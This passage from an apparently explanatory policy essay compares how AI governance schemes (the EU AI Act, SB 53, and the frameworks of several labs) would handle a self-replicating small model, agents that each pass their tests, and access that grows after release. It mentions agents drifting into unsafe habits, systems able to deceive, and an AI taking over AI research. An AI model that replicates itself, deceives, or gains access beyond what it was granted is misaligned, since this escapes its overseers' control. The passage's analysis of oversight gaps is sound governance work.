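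Liu and colleagues studied a related process they call "mis-evolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe habits or tools as it works. Reminding agents to be safe gave only superficial protection. That kind of test follows a system over time, but it wouldn't show what permissions customers were adding.

The table summarises how the schemes would deal with the three cases:

| Scheme | Small model that replicates | Agents that each pass | Access that grows after release |
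|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission designates it | Unlikely | Partly, through reach |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if the Commission designates it | Possibly | Yes, if the developer finds out |
| SB 53 | No | No | Only after some serious incidents |
| Anthropic | No | Yes, if they speed up AI research | Yes, for systems able to deceive |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Only their own models, and only if they also cross another line | Unlikely | Only if new tools add a listed ability |
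| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, but it can't stop the release | Tested, but without a line | Partly |

Broader screening would catch more of these cases but also produce more false alarms. If regulators investigated every small model that could copy a file to another computer and every group of agents that shared a calendar, they would soon start ignoring the results, as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails. It would take less work to test widely used open-weight models for replication before release, whatever their size, and to repeat checks only on systems that control something critical.

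Amodei supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the SAFE AI Act would require it. These evaluators could see unreleased models and how much access the models have within the company, so they would be well placed to notice an AI system taking over AI research. But most of the purchasing system's access is at its customers' offices, and none of these schemes requires an ordinary firm to tell anyone when it removes a payment limit.
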